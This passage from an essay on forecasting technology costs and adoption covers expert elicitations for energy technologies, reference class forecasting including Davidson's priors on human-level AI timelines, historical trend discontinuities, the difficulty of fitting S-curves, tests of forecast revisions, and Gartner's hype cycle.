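Published expert forecasts of battery prices show a similar pattern of repeated revision. Hoekstra and Alkemade (2025), in *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, reanalysed 1,100 forecasts about electric trucks and their batteries. A curve fitted to all the battery forecasts gives a price of $170 per kilowatt-hour in 2030 and $100 in 2050, but the actual price was already about $100 in 2024.

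More recent forecasts gave lower battery prices, and the decline roughly matched the learning curve, in which prices have fallen 28% with each doubling of cumulative production. Hoekstra and Alkemade conclude that experts' forecasts follow the historical data instead of improving on it. This seems right on average, though publication year explains only about half of the variation between forecasts.

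They recommend using the learning curve as the default forecast. Theirs starts at $150 in 2022 and falls by 6% a year, reaching $91 in 2030 and $27 in 2050. At that rate, the price would have been about $133 in 2024, a third higher than the actual price. The learning curve was much closer than the experts but also underestimated progress, as the models did in the comparison of six energy technologies.

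### Which experts give better answers?

The 2015 wind experts who forecast offshore wind best tended to be among the 22 people the organisers had picked out beforehand as leading experts. For onshore wind, experts on whole turbines or wind farms did better than component specialists, and people who knew several regions also did better. It made no difference whether the experts worked for a company, a university or a government.

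The more accurate experts were also more optimistic and gave wider ranges. But when progress is faster than almost anyone expects, optimists will look like the best forecasters whether or not they know more, as the experts did on AI in the 2022 tournament. The leading wind experts of 2015 may have been better informed or just more optimistic. In the 2020 survey, the new group of leading experts gave much the same forecasts as the other respondents.

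Nemet and colleagues combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture and two kinds of bioenergy. They measured uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles divided by the median. If an expert's 10th percentile is $40, median is $60 and 90th percentile is $100, the uncertainty is (100 − 40) / 60, or 1.0.

Of the choices organisers make, the interview format mattered most. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, mainly because their best-case costs were lower. In the example, lowering the 10th percentile from $40 to $20 would raise the uncertainty by the same proportion, to 1.33. An interviewer may get experts to consider possibilities they would otherwise dismiss, but experts who agree to an interview may also be more open-minded to begin with.

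Where experts worked had a smaller and less consistent effect. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of experts in private companies, mostly because of the nuclear experts. In their best-case estimates, academics were more optimistic than industry experts about nuclear power and carbon capture but more pessimistic about biofuels. In Tichy's surveys, by contrast, business experts were the more optimistic group. Commercial interest evidently doesn't always make experts more optimistic. People in the nuclear industry may be less optimistic because they know more about what goes wrong when companies build reactors.

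These results show what changes experts' answers, but not which answers are right, because the forecasts are for 2030. Since experts' ranges are usually too narrow and their energy cost forecasts have mostly been too high, wider ranges with lower best-case costs are probably an improvement.

### Two attempts to improve elicitation

Technical experts may know little about the conditions in which their technology has to succeed. Many of the solar experts in 2007 were unfamiliar with capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum output that it actually produces, which is basic to the cost of electricity.

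A hybrid procedure developed in 2021 supplements technical specialists' knowledge by going back and forth between them and people who understand policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on political, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. But the pilot can't show whether the briefings made the forecasts more accurate, because a briefing that merely made everyone less certain would also widen the ranges.

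The other approach asks experts to rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its costs. Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024), in *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, divided a new technology into components. Experts rated how complex each component was and how much it had to vary from one site to another. The researchers then gave each component the learning rate of mature technologies with similar ratings. A simple, standardised component gets a high rate, like that of solar panels, while a complex component that engineers must redesign for every site gets a low one.

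*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) reports a test of the method on technologies whose costs were already known. The results overlapped with the record by 83–100% for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. This is encouraging, but such a test is easier to pass when everyone knows how solar panels turned out. For direct air capture, the method gives a cost of $226 to $835 per tonne of carbon dioxide once the world has built enough machines to remove a billion tonnes a year. In 2024 the machines removed about 10,000 tonnes, so a direct test of this estimate is a long way off.

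Geothermal power, which uses heat from underground, may provide a test sooner. In 2024 the International Energy Agency used an expert elicitation to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Mueller and colleagues found that the cost of a geothermal plant had risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity worldwide. The exact figure is uncertain, but the cost very probably rose. Developers used the best sites first, and each new site has different rock and different rules. Mueller and colleagues also rated two newer designs, one of which fractures the rock to let water through, and concluded that neither is likely to become cheaper worldwide as quickly as solar or wind did.

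Even with a learning rate of 20%, an 80% fall in cost would take about seven doublings of capacity, or 150 times as much. Geothermal power as a whole can't grow that much by 2035. Such growth is more plausible for the new designs if only their own plants count as experience, because companies have built so few. As Atouife and Jenkins found for electrolysers, the choice of what to count as experience can change a forecast more than the choice of learning rate.

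### When should forecasters trust experts over a trend?

The strongest argument for experts is that they can foresee a break in a trend. They did so for offshore wind in 2015. So did the organisers of the genome sequencing programme, though they were funding the research behind the break. Engineers also foresaw the limit on clock speeds, but the chip industry's 2001 roadmap still forecast steep rises. Experts' useful knowledge therefore may not reach their industry's published forecasts.

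Fear of looking foolish may be one reason experts underestimate cost declines. Gambhir, a researcher who studies energy forecasts, told the news site Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years. The cost of building solar plants fell by that much between 2010 and 2020. Anonymity might help, but it was not enough in 2007, when the solar researchers did not reveal who gave which answer.

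The evidence that experts can foresee policy changes is weaker. The wind experts seem to have underestimated the effect of auctions. Many of the solar experts assumed that governments would increase support more than tenfold, but their price forecasts were still too high.

*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the research centre CMCC's summary of the six-technology comparison, points out that experts may be the only source of information about technologies too new to have a cost record. The comparison doesn't show how well experts forecast such technologies, because it could include only technologies with enough data to run the models. In one of the few results for a technology with almost no record, experts in the 2022 tournament forecast 60 times as much direct air capture as there was in 2024.

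## Can the change of sign be seen coming?

Forecasters can look for a coming switch from overestimates to underestimates by comparing a technology with similar past cases, fitting an S-curve to its growth, studying how earlier forecasts have been revised, or placing it on Gartner's hype cycle. None of these methods has reliably given advance warning. Some can show that current forecasts are biased, but not how long the bias will last.

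### Starting from similar cases

In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo distinguished forecasting by working through the steps of the plan at hand (the inside view) from forecasting based on how similar efforts turned out (the outside view). Kahneman's example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the team took eight years. After they made their estimates, one member recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

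Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects and co-wrote the comparison of explanations for inaccurate project forecasts, turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project within that distribution, and correct its planners' estimate accordingly.

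Suppose a city estimates that a tram line will cost $500 million. If half of past tram lines overran by at least 30% and a fifth overran by at least 60%, the city should expect to pay about $650 million. To keep the risk of going over budget to one in five, it should budget $800 million.

The method works best when there are many similar finished projects. Technologies have fewer close matches, and lists of past technologies tend to leave out the failures. A forecaster may also find several plausible classes for the same technology.

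Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this approach to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. The report, written for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, treats each year since AI research began in 1956 as an attempt that could have succeeded. Davidson uses a reference class to estimate the chance of success in the first year as 1 in N. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in (N + *n*). If N is 300, the 64 failed years up to 2020 lower it to 1 in 364.

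Davidson used four classes. The last column of the table applies the formula to each.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of human-level AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or more strictly 1 in 300 | Below 9%, or 4% |
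| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | About 6% |

The first class alone yields the full range of answers, because its history can be interpreted in different ways. Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to achieve, but the list includes only successes. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant. The chance by 2036 also depends on what counts as an attempt. With Davidson's central assumptions, it is 4% if each year counts as one, 8% if attempts depend on researchers' working time and 15% if they depend on computing power.

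The yearly version's estimate also falls during a take-off, when it should rise. With N at 300, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 4.2% at the end of 2020. Six more years without human-level AI lower it to 2.6%, even though AI test scores exceeded most forecasts in those years. Davidson deliberately left out AI's actual progress and meant the result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, so a forecaster who relied on it alone would have missed the change.

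Mathematical conjectures show how slowly the base rate for a reference class responds to new events. At the start of 2026, six of the Millennium Prize problems were still open. If each had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved that year, the chance of two or more being solved was about 1 in 2,000, yet AI helped to solve two between September and November. If the 1 in 170 rate came from 100 solved conjectures and a combined 17,000 years of waiting, adding the six problems' record for 2026 would raise it only to 1 in 167.

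### How often do trends jump?

Past cases can also show how often progress suddenly breaks from its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. The researchers found candidates through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each new data point was. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 over five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

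They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them more than a hundred, but many of the trends were too patchy for a jump to mean much. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or about 2% over 20 years. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But most of the jumps came after 1800, and some trends go back thousands of years, so the rate for modern technologies could be higher than the average.

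Forecasts can also go badly wrong without a jump of this size. Sequencing costs fell 21-fold between October 2007 and October 2008. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken about seven years, so the jump was only about six years, too small for AI Impacts to count. Solar power took off without a sudden break in its cost trend.

Some jumps could have been predicted from a trend other than the record that jumped. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that aircraft were improving faster than ships for years before they could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, roughly quadrupled the record speed for a crossing. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, which Grace argues could have been predicted by watching the speed of rockets. Neither jump could have been predicted from earlier crossing records, because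 the new technology had not yet crossed the ocean.

Other jumps had no such trend behind them. Physicists understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

A jump may be a warning of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. A jump also doesn't show that demand will follow. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

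### Why early data can't find the ceiling

A more direct approach is to fit an S-curve to a technology's growth so far and read off the midpoint and ceiling. Such growth curves remain among the most popular extrapolation methods, according to Tsai and colleagues.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this usually fails before the midpoint. On a logistic curve, yearly growth is

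*y*′ = *k* · *y* · (1 − *y*/L)

where *y* is the current level, *k* is the growth rate and L is the ceiling. While *y* is small, the part in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect on growth. Early data can reveal *k*, but they contain very little information about L.

The invented household technology has a ceiling of 100%, but two other logistic curves in the table, with ceilings of 25% and 50%, pass through the same points in years 5 and 10. Their growth rates are slightly higher, at 0.33 and 0.31 a year instead of 0.30.

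| Year | Ceiling of 25% | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 15 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| 20 | 21.5 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 24.8 | 49.0 | 95.3 |

Over the first ten years the three curves differ by at most about 0.06 percentage points. A yearly survey of 1,000 households would typically be off by about 0.6 points around year 9, ten times the largest gap between the curves. By year 20 the curves are easy to tell apart, but the technology with the highest ceiling is already at its midpoint.

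Published error sizes are consistent with this. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to US crude oil produced by traditional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the estimated ceiling has a margin of error of only ±2.8% at 95% confidence. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings from simulated data for the early and middle parts of a curve.

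Even these margins assume that growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then starts to slow. Below that point, even perfect data could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Similarly, if early buyers behave differently from everyone else, early data provide little information about how the rest will behave.

The errors also tend to go in one direction. Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasters who fit S-curves typically put the midpoint close to the present. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving forward with the forecast date until the true midpoint arrived. Real forecasts have also put the peak too early. One paper published in July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October and reach 14.12 million infections in all. By September 2021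 there had been at least ten times as many. Forecasts that world oil production was about to peak also failed for decades.

Placing the curve's midpoint in the present implies a ceiling of twice the current level. In year 15 of the household example, that ceiling would be about 36%, but the true share is 50% five years later. Someone who refitted the curve every year would therefore keep raising the forecasts, but they would still be too low.

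Combining many curves helps but doesn't remove this problem. Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, tested up to 72 model variants for each of eight energy technologies in 39 countries and weighted them by how well they had predicted the past. The variants that used the logistic curve did worst on average. In a test on 2017–2022, the weighted combination was more accurate than any single variant, and most outcomes fell within its ranges. But its median forecast tended to be too low for solar power, heat pumps and electric cars, which were taking off, and too high for biogas.

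### What revisions give away

Forecasters who keep revising a forecast in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly, because a forecaster who knows they will raise a forecast again next year should raise it now. The economist William Nordhaus turned this into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). He reasoned that a good forecast already uses all the available information, including past forecasts, so only news should change it, and earlier revisions should not predict later ones.

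The test uses successive forecasts of one fixed event, such as solar capacity in 2030. Each revision is the new forecast minus the previous one, and the tester estimates *b* in

revision = *b* × previous revision + news

For an efficient forecast, *b* is zero. If *b* is 0.5, forecasters who have just raised their forecast by 10 GW will on average raise it by another 5 GW next time. Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation between revisions.

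According to *Analyzing fixed-event forecast revisions* (2013), economists usually read a positive correlation between successive forecast revisions as a sign that forecasters smooth their revisions, and a negative one as a sign that they overreact. In *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, Lahiri studied forecasts of US growth, inflation and unemployment from 1985 to 2020 and found overreaction that was widespread but very small.

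For green hydrogen, the test revealed the bias at the first revision but not how much of it remained. Companies' plans for 2023 shrank from 4.3 GW, as announced by 2021, to 2.6 GW a year later. Another cut of 1.7 GW the following year would have left 0.9 GW, and the actual figure was 1.0 GW. But a third cut of that size would have taken the total below zero, whereas 0.3 GW opened on time.

Solar forecasts show the same problem on a larger scale. Projections for 2000 kept falling from decade to decade, and later projections kept rising. The US Energy Information Administration raised its renewables forecast for 2040 by 60% between 2017 and 2019, according to Boston University. In each period, a forecaster could have improved on the published figures by moving them further in the direction of the latest revisions. In 2025, the same rule would have led a forecaster to raise the forecasts for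 2026 just before analysts began cutting them.

Some AI forecasters have changed direction too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks individuals who have forecast human-level AI more than once, because an average can move only because different people answered. Two of them had been moving their dates later, but moved them earlier in 2026.

Repeated revisions in one direction don't always mean that forecasters are biased. Davidson's estimate of the probability of human-level AI by 2036 falls each year that it doesn't arrive, because less time is left. With N at 300, the estimate of 4.2% at the end of 2020 had a 99.7% chance of falling to 4.0% a year later and a 0.3% chance of rising to 100%. The average of those outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 4.2%, so the forecast is efficient even though it will almost certainly fall next.

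A short run of revisions is also weak evidence. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, five in a row would all go the same way one time in 16. A reliable test therefore needs many forecasts of many events, but a new technology may have only one series with a handful of revisions. Pooling data from several technologies helps only if the surprises that affect them are independent.

### Does the hype cycle come round?

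Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations for a technology peak, collapse and then recover, would give the most specific warning if technologies regularly followed it. A forecaster could then lower optimistic forecasts near the peak and raise pessimistic ones after the collapse. The model describes expectations rather than forecast errors, but a regular pattern would still help identify when forecasts were likely to be wrong.

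Researchers have found little evidence that the switch from overoptimism to underestimation can be seen coming. Dedehayir and Steinert's 2016 review, *The hype cycle model*, found that Gartner's own records of technologies did not consistently fit the sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide use. In 2024 The Economist traced a set of breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth had followed that sequence. Many others had spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that did slump never recovered. On those figures, a forecaster who took every collapse in expectations as a sign of a coming take-off would be wrong more often than right.
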